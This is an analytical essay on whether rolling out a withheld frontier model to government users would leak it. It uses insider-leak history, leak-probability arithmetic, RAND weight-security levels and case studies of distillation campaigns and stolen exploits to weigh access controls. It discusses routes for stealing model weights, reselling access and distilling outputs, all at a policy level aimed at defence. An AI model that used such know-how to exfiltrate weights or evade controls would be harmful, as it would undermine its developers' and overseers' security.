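Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod. The job required a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried Top Secret intelligence, but it did not require studying the war in Ukraine. In 2022 Teixeira began sharing classified information with a small group on Discord, first as typed text and later as photographs of documents. Members of the group reposted some of the material elsewhere. News outlets reported on it in April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira within days. The Washington Times (2023) reported that there were more than 40 images. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence that November.

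Teixeira leaked far fewer documents than Snowden but did serious damage, because the documents were only weeks or months old and concerned an ongoing war. The number of documents leaked is therefore a poor measure of harm.

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* blames the leak on Teixeira's own actions, but adds that members of his unit failed to act after they learned he was looking for intelligence. The Air Force inspector general found that a colleague saw him taking notes on classified material in September 2022. The next month supervisors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, and in January 2023 someone again saw him reading material that had nothing to do with his job. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of the few people who knew most about this would probably have ended his access months earlier.

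According to the Air Force's statement, investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was disclosing classified information, although The Washington Times reported that they had known about his alleged posts. The supervisors knew only that Teixeira, a technician, was reading things he had no reason to read. This is less damning but more useful as a lesson, because a supervisor can expect to see this kind of warning before a leak.

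The investigators also blamed poor supervision of the night shift, the unit's confusion about how to report security incidents, and a failure to pass on the findings of clearance investigations. Another factor was the "conflation of classified system access with the 'Need to Know' principle", meaning people treated an account on a system as permission to read what was on it. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to a colonel. Col. Sean Riley lost command of the wing, and the Air Force gave the work of Teixeira's group to other units.

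### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Insiders have continued to leak since then. In January 2025 Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, pleaded guilty to leaking Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and in June received a 37-month sentence. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an information technology specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division responsible for detecting insider threats. Prosecutors accused Laatsch of copying out classified information by hand for a foreign government. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator in Maryland who worked for a contractor and held a Top Secret clearance, with unlawfully keeping classified reports.

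The charges against Laatsch and Perez-Lugones were only accusations when prosecutors announced them, and three cases can't establish a trend. The cases do suggest that better monitoring since 2013 has not ended the problem. Monitoring may have helped catch leakers sooner, because the FBI arrested Rahman about a month after the documents appeared online, whereas Snowden copied files for most of a year without anyone stopping him.

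### Whether fewer users would have prevented the leaks

Cutting the number of ordinary readers would have done little to prevent either leak, because Snowden and Teixeira both had access as technicians. If the NSA had given accounts to half as many analysts in 2012, Snowden would still have had one because he maintained the computers. He moved to an analyst's job only after months of copying documents. Teixeira's unit would also have needed a technician, however few people read the intelligence.

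Halving the number of administrators might have roughly halved the chance that one of them would leak as Snowden did. Smaller networks need fewer administrators, so the size of the user base does affect the risk indirectly. A large user base can also weaken vetting, because an organisation that has to investigate hundreds of thousands of people is more likely to accept a reinvestigation as thin as Snowden's than one that hires a few dozen a year.

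The stronger connection between leaks and the size of the user base is through sharing. Some of Snowden's documents came from the NSA's internal network and others from a Top Secret network that the whole intelligence community uses. After the attacks of September 2001, officials blamed agencies for keeping information from each other and opened the agencies' systems more widely. The NSA told the Pentagon's auditors that the shift from "need to know" to "need to share" was among the changes that had transformed its computing. Wider sharing let more people reach a given document, which makes leaks more frequent, and let each person reach more documents, which makes each leak bigger.

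Excess privilege therefore explains most of what Snowden could do, and unreported warnings explain why Teixeira could continue for so long. The number of users was a background condition in both cases. Someone who expects a rollout to leak can fairly reply that a large organisation will always have a few people with too much access and a few supervisors who ignore warning signs. But that is a claim about probability, so it needs a numerical estimate of how likely a leak is.

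### The chance of at least one leak

For *N* independent users, each with a yearly chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is one minus the chance that nobody leaks:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The best-known estimate of *p*, about four in a million, comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examined how long a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could stay secret. With that value, the chance of a leak within a year is about 0.04% for 100 users, 4% for 10,000 and 98% for a million. While the chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of users. Once a leak is almost certain, more users barely change the chance of having one, but they still add to the number of leaks, which would average about four a year for a million users.

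Grimes's own formula gives a lower risk for very large groups. It first calculates the chance of a leak in a year, as above, then uses that chance as the average number of leaks per year in a second formula. Because a chance cannot exceed one, the average cannot exceed one leak a year, and the yearly risk cannot rise above about 63% however many people know the secret. The two methods agree closely for 10,000 people, but the simpler one is better for a million, since two people can leak in the same year.

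A rollout reaches a million users gradually, so the risk estimate has to account for growth. The original paper handled groups of changing size incorrectly. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that some of the curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error, which did not affect the results for groups of constant size. An agency can account for growth by adding up user-years. A platform with half a million users for six months and 1.5 million for the next six has had a million user-years, and its risk for the year is again about 98%.

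### Where four in a million comes from

Grimes derived *p* from three secrets that came out. For each, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved for *p*.

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated *p* per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
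| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI's unsound forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 |

In the Tuskegee study, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Grimes used the lowest of the three values to be as generous as possible to the supposed conspirators.

The lowest value comes from Snowden's leak, so using it to predict that a large agency will have another Snowden is close to circular. The 98% for a million users means only that a group 33 times the size of the NSA, leaking at the NSA's rate, will almost certainly have a leak within a year.

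The rate could also be too high or too low. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's total staff, and Grimes notes that far fewer people probably knew of the surveillance programme, which would make the true *p* higher. But Snowden was a contractor and probably wasn't included in that total, and adding the agency's contractors would make *p* lower. Everyone with an account on the network is the better group to count as potential leakers, since Snowden took many documents about programmes he did not work on.

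A more serious problem is that all three secrets came out. An estimate based only on exposed secrets leaves out those that large groups kept successfully, so it will tend to be too high. Grimes acknowledges that this may bias the estimate but thinks the other cautious choices more than make up for it. It is impossible to tell whether they do, because nobody can count the secrets that have never come out.

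Another commenter in the same online discussion objected that three cases can't give a general rate when one is over 50 times the other two. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that the paper had used the lowest. The three cases show that ordinary organisations can have rates between about four and a few hundred per million, but not which rate a particular agency will have.

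The motives in these cases may not carry over to AI models either. The health official who exposed the Tuskegee study, the FBI chemist who exposed the forensic tests and Snowden all said they were revealing wrongdoing. An official with access to a withheld model may see nothing wrong in it, and so have less reason to go to the press. But a model that finds flaws in software is useful to its holder and worth money to criminals, whereas people can do little with evidence of a scandal except publish it.

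### Espionage cases as a base rate

A second way to estimate *p* is to divide the number of people caught by the number who had access. The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies since 1987. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2008) counted 173 of them between 1947 and 2007, or slightly fewer than three a year. If the cleared population had always been 4.9 million, the total FAS reported for 2012, the rate would be about 0.6 per million per year, roughly a seventh of Grimes's figure.

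The division is crude, because some of the 173 may not have held clearances and the number of cleared people changed greatly over six decades. But it avoids the bias towards exposed secrets, because the denominator includes the millions of people who never gave anything away. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) reports that the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage in 1985, the record year. Even for that year, the same division gives only about 2.2 per million.

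The count is too low for other reasons. It leaves out spies who were never caught, and a study of espionage may miss people like Teixeira, who showed documents to friends and had no foreign government behind him. PERSEREC later widened its research for this reason. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) covered all publicly known cases in which someone deliberately took Defense Department resources without permission. The rate may also have risen. An essay on the psychology of leaking, published by the CIA, says that an earlier article, from 2003, left the subject out because leaking was not then a leading threat. It attributes the change partly to the internet, mobile devices and social media.

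The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Users | Espionage rate (0.6 per million) | Grimes's lowest rate (4 per million) | Grimes's highest rate (245 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 4% | 91% |
| 200,000 | 11% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 45% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes's lowest rate, four per million, would mean about 17 leakers a year among the 4.2 million people who held clearances in 2019. Prosecutors bring fewer cases than that in most years, which suggests that the rate is too high for leaks that lead to charges. It could still be too low for leaks in general, since officials talk to reporters about secret matters much more often than anyone goes to prison for it. With a million users, the chance of a leak in the first year ranges from even to nearly certain, depending on the rate used. At the espionage rate, the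 chance of a leak reaches 95% after five years, so the choice of rate mainly affects how soon the first leak comes.

An agency with 10,000 users would expect less than one leak per century at the espionage rate, but two or three a year at Grimes's highest rate.

### Users who do not act independently

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the same *p* and explicitly made two assumptions that are not true of real organisations. The first is that leaks are independent of one another. The second is that the process is memoryless, so a person who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it tomorrow as a newcomer.

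Differences between users are the smaller difficulty. If some users are more likely to leak than others but all still act independently, the formula remains nearly correct with the average *p*. The overall risk then depends on the sum of everyone's individual risks. If administrators and disaffected staff account for most of that sum, removing a hundred thousand ordinary users may hardly reduce it, while removing a few hundred administrators could reduce it a lot.

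Shared causes are a bigger problem for the formula. In Teixeira's unit, poor supervision and a loose idea of need-to-know raised the risk from everyone at once. As an invented example, suppose that in half of all years an agency's controls work perfectly and nobody can leak, and in the other half *p* is eight in a million. The average is still four in a million, but the chance that a million users leak at least once in a year falls from 98% to about 50%. In general, when risks rise and fall together, leaks come in clusters with quiet years between them. The formula then overstates the chance that a given year will have a leak and understates how many leaks a bad year can have. A few years without a leak would also be weaker evidence that an agency's controls work.

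Users also influence each other. One of Snowden's colleagues in Hawaii remembered him defending Chelsea Manning, the army private who had given hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. A leak may encourage another, or it may prevent one by leading an agency to tighten its controls. Snowden's colleagues contributed more directly by giving him their credentials. In the formula they count as people who did not leak, although some of the documents came through their accounts.

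### Bletchley Park and the Manhattan Project

Two secrets from the Second World War offer a rough test, because historians now know what happened to them. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages, including those encrypted with the Enigma machine. Near the end of the war, about 9,000 people worked there and at its outstations. The British public learned of the codebreakers' success only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

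If 9,000 people kept the secret for the 29 years after 1945, they had about 261,000 person-years in which to reveal it. At Grimes's lowest rate, four leaks per million person-years, the expected number of leaks is just over one and the chance of none is about 35%, so Bletchley Park's silence is consistent with that rate. It does rule out his highest rate, 245 per million, as a general rule, because that rate would have produced about 64 leaks. This test somewhat favors the formula because it ignores the commanders and American allies who also knew, and counting them would lower the chance of such a long silence.

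But Bletchley Park did leak. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union, and the public knew nothing about it for decades. A foreign intelligence service can have a secret that hasn't reached the newspapers, and it has good reason to keep quiet about it. The absence of news about a foreign government using a withheld model is therefore weak evidence that none is doing so.

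The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, applied need-to-know in its strictest form, dividing the work so that most of them did not know what they were making. The public did not learn about the bomb until the United States used it on Hiroshima in August 1945, but the Soviet Union had been receiving information for years. Its sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass.

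For the project as a whole, the formula's prediction is not far from the actual result. If 100,000 people worked on it for three years, a rate of four leaks per million people per year predicts 1.2 leaks. For Los Alamos, the prediction is far too low. The laboratory employed only a few thousand people. If 5,000 people worked there for two years, the formula predicts 0.04 leaks, but there were at least three spies. That implies a rate of around 300 per million per year, slightly above Grimes's highest.

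Los Alamos was different because a foreign government badly wanted its secrets and people who sympathised with that government had legitimate access to them. Fuchs arrived with a group of British scientists, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. Dividing the work into compartments kept the bomb's design from tens of thousands of workers at the project's factories, but it could not prevent leaks by the people who needed to know the design to build the bomb.

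At any of these rates, a million users would probably produce a leak within a few years, so the premise that user bases of that size leak is sound. But anyone who concludes that a smaller group would be safe has to assume that *p* stays the same as the group shrinks. If a rival state wants a withheld model as much as the Soviet Union wanted the bomb, it will concentrate on the few people who can reach the weights. At the Los Alamos rate, 1,000 such people would have about a one in four chance of a leak each year, even if nobody else in the government had ever used the model.

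## What could escape from a model in internal use

Snowden and Teixeira took documents, but an official with hosted access to a withheld model has no copy of it to take. This is the main objection to using those leaks to predict what would follow a rollout. It applies to the premise that what leaks would give outsiders much of what a release would.

Insiders could copy the weights from the server, share access to the model, pass on its outputs for distillation, reveal what it can do, or hand over results of its work, such as undisclosed software flaws. They could also help others do any of these things.

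### Stolen weights

To use a model, a thief who has its weights needs only its architecture, which is the design the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run it. The American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. It knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had already leaked irreversibly.

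RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice applied everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 should stop disgruntled employees and organised criminals, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritise, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it. An agency worried about its own staff therefore needs at least SL3, and one worried about foreign intelligence services needs SL4 or SL5.

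To reach SL3, an organisation has to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights and require those people to use software that hinders copying. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Either way, the number has little to do with how many people use the model.

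A rollout increases the risk of the weights being stolen if it adds copies of them, as deploying the model on several classified networks would. RAND warned that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, however well the others are secured.

SL5 is still only a goal. In 2025, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone would not produce it, although AI companies have strong reasons to protect their property. Better software alone would not close some of the routes to the weights that Nevo lists, such as bribery, extortion and vendors with access to information. In March, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of the requirements. Their task force, which includes security engineers from AI companies, wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. They are planning for an attacker comparable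 to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks inside a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data can leave, so that a thief who got past every other control still couldn't move the weights out quickly. RAND had included a similar limit at SL4 after a heated debate in which some of its experts considered the idea extremely useful and others expected it to be ineffective and to interfere with legitimate work.

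The draft gives no figure for the limit, but rough arithmetic shows how one might work. RAND described the weights of frontier models as reaching terabytes, so suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. With no limit, they could be sent out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Now suppose the agency sets a daily limit two-thirds above the volume of answers its users normally receive, counting each word as six bytes.

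| Users | Words received per user per day | Normal traffic per day | Daily limit | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.5 megabytes | 2.5 megabytes | About 2,200 years |
| 200,000 | 5,000 | 6 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes | 200 days |
| 1,000,000, many running agents | 50,000 | 300 gigabytes | 500 gigabytes | 4 days |

These assumptions are invented. They favour the thief by allowing use of the whole daily limit, which would leave no capacity for anyone else and soon bring complaints. But a thief might compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and need only a quarter of the time.

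Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. A very large rollout makes that condition harder to meet, especially if staff run agents that produce text all day. The agency could reduce the traffic by processing more inside the enclave, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer. Even so, ordinary use can make the weights easier to steal, even when users have no direct access to them.

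An agency that served a model over the internet could not meet this standard. RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If that is still true, such a state may be able to steal the weights from the developer whether or not any agency uses the model, and the rollout would add only the risk from the extra copies.

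Nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights. The thief gets everything they would have gotten if the weights had been published. Other outsiders get nothing unless the thief shares the weights, and a foreign intelligence service would probably keep them to itself.

### Shared and stolen access

Any user can give an outsider access, either deliberately, by lending a login, or accidentally, by losing one. A vendor's employee can do the same, as happened when the Discord group used Mythos Preview in April 2026. The outsider can then use the model, with whatever safeguards the account has, until somebody closes it.

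Companies already buy and sell such access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies have reached Claude through proxy services that resell access, although Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' requests, which made misuse harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

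An agency can more easily stop account sharing because its accounts belong to known employees, and an employee whose account it closes can't sign up again under another name. But an official could instead ask the model an outsider's questions. The operator would see an authorised person using the model at work, and could detect a problem only from the questions themselves.

An intruder who went unnoticed for two weeks and worked as fast as Booz Allen's analyst did with Mythos Preview could examine a lot of software. Closing the account would end the intruder's access to the model, but the intruder would keep the answers already obtained. Until then, the intruder would have roughly the access that a public hosted product offers, or more if the account were unfiltered, while the rest of the public would still have none.

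### Outputs used for distillation

In the same post, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of large campaigns to distil Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It said the companies targeted the abilities it thought set Claude apart, such as writing code and using software tools.

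Anthropic competes with these companies and used the post to argue for export controls on chips, so it had reasons to stress the threat. But its evidence is fairly specific. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In the post, Anthropic doesn't report how much any of the three companies' models improved.

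The campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for one person. They stood out because many coordinated accounts sent a large volume of similar requests aimed at the same few abilities. An insider working alone would leave a much less noticeable pattern. If an official's normal quota were 100 exchanges on each of 250 working days, or 25,000 a year, the official would need six years to match DeepSeek's campaign, 136 to match Moonshot's and 520 to match MiniMax's.

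One insider's quota therefore looks far too small to copy a model's broad abilities, but it could be enough for a narrower purpose. Anthropic notes that some distillers want only tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. One official could collect that many in a year or two. A few thousand good examples might also help an already strong model learn one skill, such as recognising a certain kind of software flaw. Agents would make collection faster, and an official whose agents made 2,000 requests a day would pass DeepSeek's total in 75 days.

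Whoever keeps the logs is a bigger danger than any single user. If 200,000 people each have 20 exchanges a day, the system records 4 million a day, and in four days it records about as many as all three campaigns combined. Most would be about memos and travel claims, so they would be less useful for training than answers to questions a distiller had designed. But an administrator could take them all at once without sending the model any suspicious requests. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, partly because of distillation.

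An outsider who trains their own model on a withheld model's outputs can gain some of its abilities, and the developer can't undo that by banning accounts. The outsider must already have a capable model and enough advanced chips to train it, and still gets much less than they would from having the weights. But if they published the new model, anyone could use a weaker version of the withheld one, probably without its safeguards.

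### Knowledge of what the model can do

Anyone who uses a model learns something about its abilities and can tell other people. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examined a related risk, the loss of techniques and know-how for building better AI. It identified 44 ways to attack these insights and proposed five levels of protection modelled on those for weights. An organisation can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but RAND considers insights far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them.

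Few agency staff would know the most valuable insights, which are about how the developer trained the model. But staff could reveal which jobs the model does well, where it fails and what their agency uses it for. A rival could use this to decide what to build or which of its own systems to repair first. Nobody can take such knowledge back, but it doesn't let anyone use the model.

There is also less left to reveal about Mythos, because Anthropic's system card and Senator Warner's remarks publicised its hacking abilities. Learning what a model can do would help outsiders more if a government had one that nobody had announced. After Hiroshima, physicists knew that an atomic bomb could work, so other governments could start their own programmes without fearing that the idea was a mistake.

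### Undisclosed flaws and tools for exploiting them

The most dangerous thing a model like Mythos produces is probably code that exploits a software flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Anyone who obtains such an exploit can break into other people's systems without using the model. Even a list of flaws helps attackers until the makers have repaired them, and The Next Web reported that Mythos found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in its first month of testing. Governments and their contractors have lost exploits before. Those losses are a closer parallel than Snowden's documents because outsiders can use a stolen exploit, as they can a model.

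In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of material about hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The reviewers could not be more precise because nobody had monitored what users did on the network that held the data. Users shared administrators' passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and removable media had no effective controls. The centre also did not keep most of its sensitive cyber weapons in compartments with limited access.

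The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer and former temporary administrator of one of the servers. Managers had caught Schulte misusing administrator privileges and ordered a transfer to another division, but this did not prevent the theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. WikiLeaks made 26 disclosures from the stolen files between March and November 2017. The theft and disclosures cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Schulte's 40-year sentence also covered unrelated crimes.

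The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it a year later. Its reviewers admitted that if the employee had stolen the data for a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The centre had also not prepared ways to limit the damage if its tools became public. An agency that stores a model's findings on a poorly monitored network could also lose them without noticing.

The same review contains some evidence that large files, such as model weights, are hard to steal. The reviewers believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder of finished tools, partly because the folder was better protected and partly because its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. But they could not rule out a theft of 34 terabytes, enough for 17 copies of the imaginary 2-terabyte model, so size alone may not protect weights much where nothing limits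 the data that leaves.

By the time of the review, WikiLeaks had released mostly guides and a limited amount of source code, whereas the Shadow Brokers, a group that appeared in 2016, published working tools. Roberts (2017), in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*, reported on 14 April that the group had released a large set of NSA tools for exploiting flaws in Microsoft Windows. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained them, so the case provides little evidence about insiders but much better evidence of what can follow a loss.

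About a month later, attackers used one of those tools, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which infected computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the government for stockpiling software flaws that it often could not keep secret. Within months, the destructive NotPetya attacks had also used EternalBlue. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia.

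The damage could have been worse, but the NSA warned Microsoft once it realised that someone had stolen the tool, as the security expert Schneier explains in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*. Microsoft released a fix in March, before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and WannaCry could infect only computers that had not installed the fix. The loss of an exploit is therefore partly reversible, because the software's maker can make the exploit useless on every updated machine. But the exploit's owner has to notice the loss first, as the NSA did and the CIA did not, and many people are slow to install updates.

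Lawfare recounts that Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency and later became general manager of Trenchant, an exploit developer owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The thefts cost the company $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to just over seven years in prison. The Treasury Department stated that the broker, Operation Zero, had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, as Hansen of MeriTalk reported.

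Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones that used more than 20 flaws, shows how far an exploit can spread. Researchers at Google and the security firm iVerify described it in March 2026. Russian intelligence appears to have used it against Ukrainian targets before criminals adopted it to steal cryptocurrency from Chinese speakers. Nextgov reported that one of iVerify's founders told a webinar that an American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) notes that two former L3Harris employees later told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. That would fit with Williams being the source, but the connection is still speculation. Apple has fixed the flaws, so the kit now threatens only phones running old software.

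Schulte wrote exploits for a living, and Williams ran a company that did. Few people could produce exploits, so few had any to leak. If an agency gave all its staff a withheld model with its cyber safeguards lifted, many more people, not only specialists, could obtain an exploit by asking for one and could then sell it as Williams did. With the safeguards on, most staff couldn't get exploits from the model, and the risk would stay with the security team and whoever administers the database of its findings.

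How much could leak also depends on what a team does with the flaws it finds. If it reports each one to the software's maker, fewer usable flaws are left to leak as repairs come out, but if it saves them for spying, it builds up the kind of stockpile that the CIA and the NSA lost.

### Which losses grow with the number of users

The table compares the five channels, assuming that ordinary users have hosted access.

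| Channel | Who inside could cause the loss | What an outsider gains | Can anyone reverse it? | How close is it to public release? | What raises the risk most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Administrators of a server that holds a copy | The whole model, to run and alter freely | No | The same as published weights, for anyone who gets the copy | More copies and more administrators |
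| Shared or stolen access | Any user, or a vendor's employee with a login | Temporary use of the model | Yes, after someone notices, except for answers already given | Like a public hosted product, but for very few people | More accounts |
| Distillation | One user slowly, or a keeper of the logs quickly | Some of the abilities, in another model | No | Partial, and closer if the outsider publishes the new model | Larger logs and more people who can read them |
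| Knowledge of abilities | Anyone who uses the model or hears about it | Hints about what to build or repair | No | Distant | More users |
| Undisclosed flaws and exploits | Security staff, or any user if the filters are off | A way into particular systems | Partly, by repairing the software | A small part of what a release gives, but a very harmful one | More unfiltered accounts and a larger stock of unrepaired flaws |

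The number of people with access is a good guide to how often something will leak, but not to how much. At Grimes's lowest rate, a million users would cause about four leaks a year, while a thousand administrators would cause one every 250 years. Most of the users' leaks would give an outsider a few weeks of access or a handful of answers, but a single leak by an administrator could give away the entire model. The administrators' true rate is also probably well above the average, as the rate at Los Alamos was.

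When a hosted model has its filters on, leaks by ordinary users generally wouldn't give outsiders much of what a release would have given them. Stolen weights would, but stealing them depends on a few administrators. If the model lacks cyber safeguards, a single user could also give outsiders some of what a release would have by passing on working exploits. Fear of attacks using such exploits was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos.

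The two groups aren't fully separate. An agency that went from 50 users to a million would have to let far more data leave its servers each day and would keep much larger logs. It would probably also need more administrators. These changes would make the weights somewhat less safe, even though none of the new users could reach them.

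## Access limits that could keep internal use short of release

Before opening any accounts, an agency can decide who may use a withheld model, which version they get, where it runs and who sees the results. Each decision narrows at least one of the five channels through which the model's value could reach outsiders. Defenders of internal use argue that an agency that sets strict limits can use the model for years while outsiders get almost nothing that a release would have given them. Their case depends mainly on six measures, each of which makes the model somewhat less useful to the agency.

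### Limits on who may use the model

The simplest measure is a list on which a manager records each user's name, the task that needs the model, and the date access ends unless someone renews it. The Markle Task Force, which studied how agencies share information, proposed something similar for intelligence. Markle's *The Sweet Spot* describes "authorized use", in which access depends on a person's mission and permissions, and a log that nobody can alter records what they do.

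A list also lets the operator cut off some users without cutting off everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for all users because it could not verify nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). An agency whose list recorded citizenship could have closed only the affected accounts.

A longer list of approved users means more paperwork. If 500 users need renewal every 90 days, managers make about 2,000 decisions a year. With a million users, they make about four million, and few of those would be considered carefully. People left off the list may also borrow a colleague's login, as Snowden did, and then the list no longer shows everyone who has access.

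A special access compartment is stricter, because its members may not discuss the subject with anyone outside the group. An agency could put the model's users in one compartment, the administrators who can access the weights in another, and the flaws the model finds in a third. The CIA had not put most of its sensitive hacking tools in compartments when an employee took them in 2016. Running the model on a classified system would also bring its contractors under the industrial security rule, which doesn't normally protect a commercial model's weights.

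Compartments are expensive because they may need their own rooms and networks. If each isolated network hosts its own copy of the weights, compartments can even increase the risk that the weights are stolen, which is the most serious kind of theft. One compartment shared by several agencies would avoid this duplication, though the agencies would have to agree on who runs it. Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a problem, including most auditors.

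### Limits on what users can do with it

Hosted access keeps ordinary users away from the weights, but whoever runs the server may be able to read their requests and can cut off their access. According to Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, the NSA has been using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency has an obvious reason to keep such requests from a company. A government server shared by several agencies would keep them private but would add one more copy of the weights.

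Logging works much better for small groups. Suppose an automatic check wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand. If 50 people each have 20 exchanges a day, the check raises one false alarm a day, which someone can investigate properly. With 200,000 people, it raises 4,000. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 80 full-time staff, so the agency would probably make the check less sensitive or stop reading the alarms. A large log is also worth stealing, because the exchanges in it could be used to distill the model.

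Usage limits slow down anyone who collects outputs in bulk. They barely affect people who want help with memos, but a security team that scans a large program may need thousands of requests a day. The agency would have to exempt that team, which is also the one most likely to have the unfiltered version.

The fifth measure is to modify the model and keep its safeguards on. The federal chief information officer raised this possibility for Mythos in April, and Fable 5 shows what such a version might look like. Most staff would lose little, but security teams would be severely limited because the filters block some of the work they need the model for. Jailbreaks would also remain possible.

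Filtered access is probably the best trade-off for a whole department. If the filters are good enough for a million officials, the filtered model is close to something the public could buy, and leaked access would give outsiders little they don't already have. A department could give everyone the filtered version and reserve the unfiltered one for a few specialists. The United States had roughly this arrangement by December 2026, when GenAI.mil offered commercial models and only verified security teams could use Mythos 5.2.

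### A central team that passes on only results

Specialists can also use the model on behalf of other agencies. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, was using Mythos this way by July 2026. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also runs simulated attacks on agencies, was checking federal code repositories with the model. Two of Reuters' sources said the checks had already found many flaws. Nobody has disclosed how serious the flaws were or which agencies' code the team had checked. According to Kelley, officials had also considered having CISA scan agencies' networks for flaws visible from the internet, but it isn't clear whether those scans ever started.

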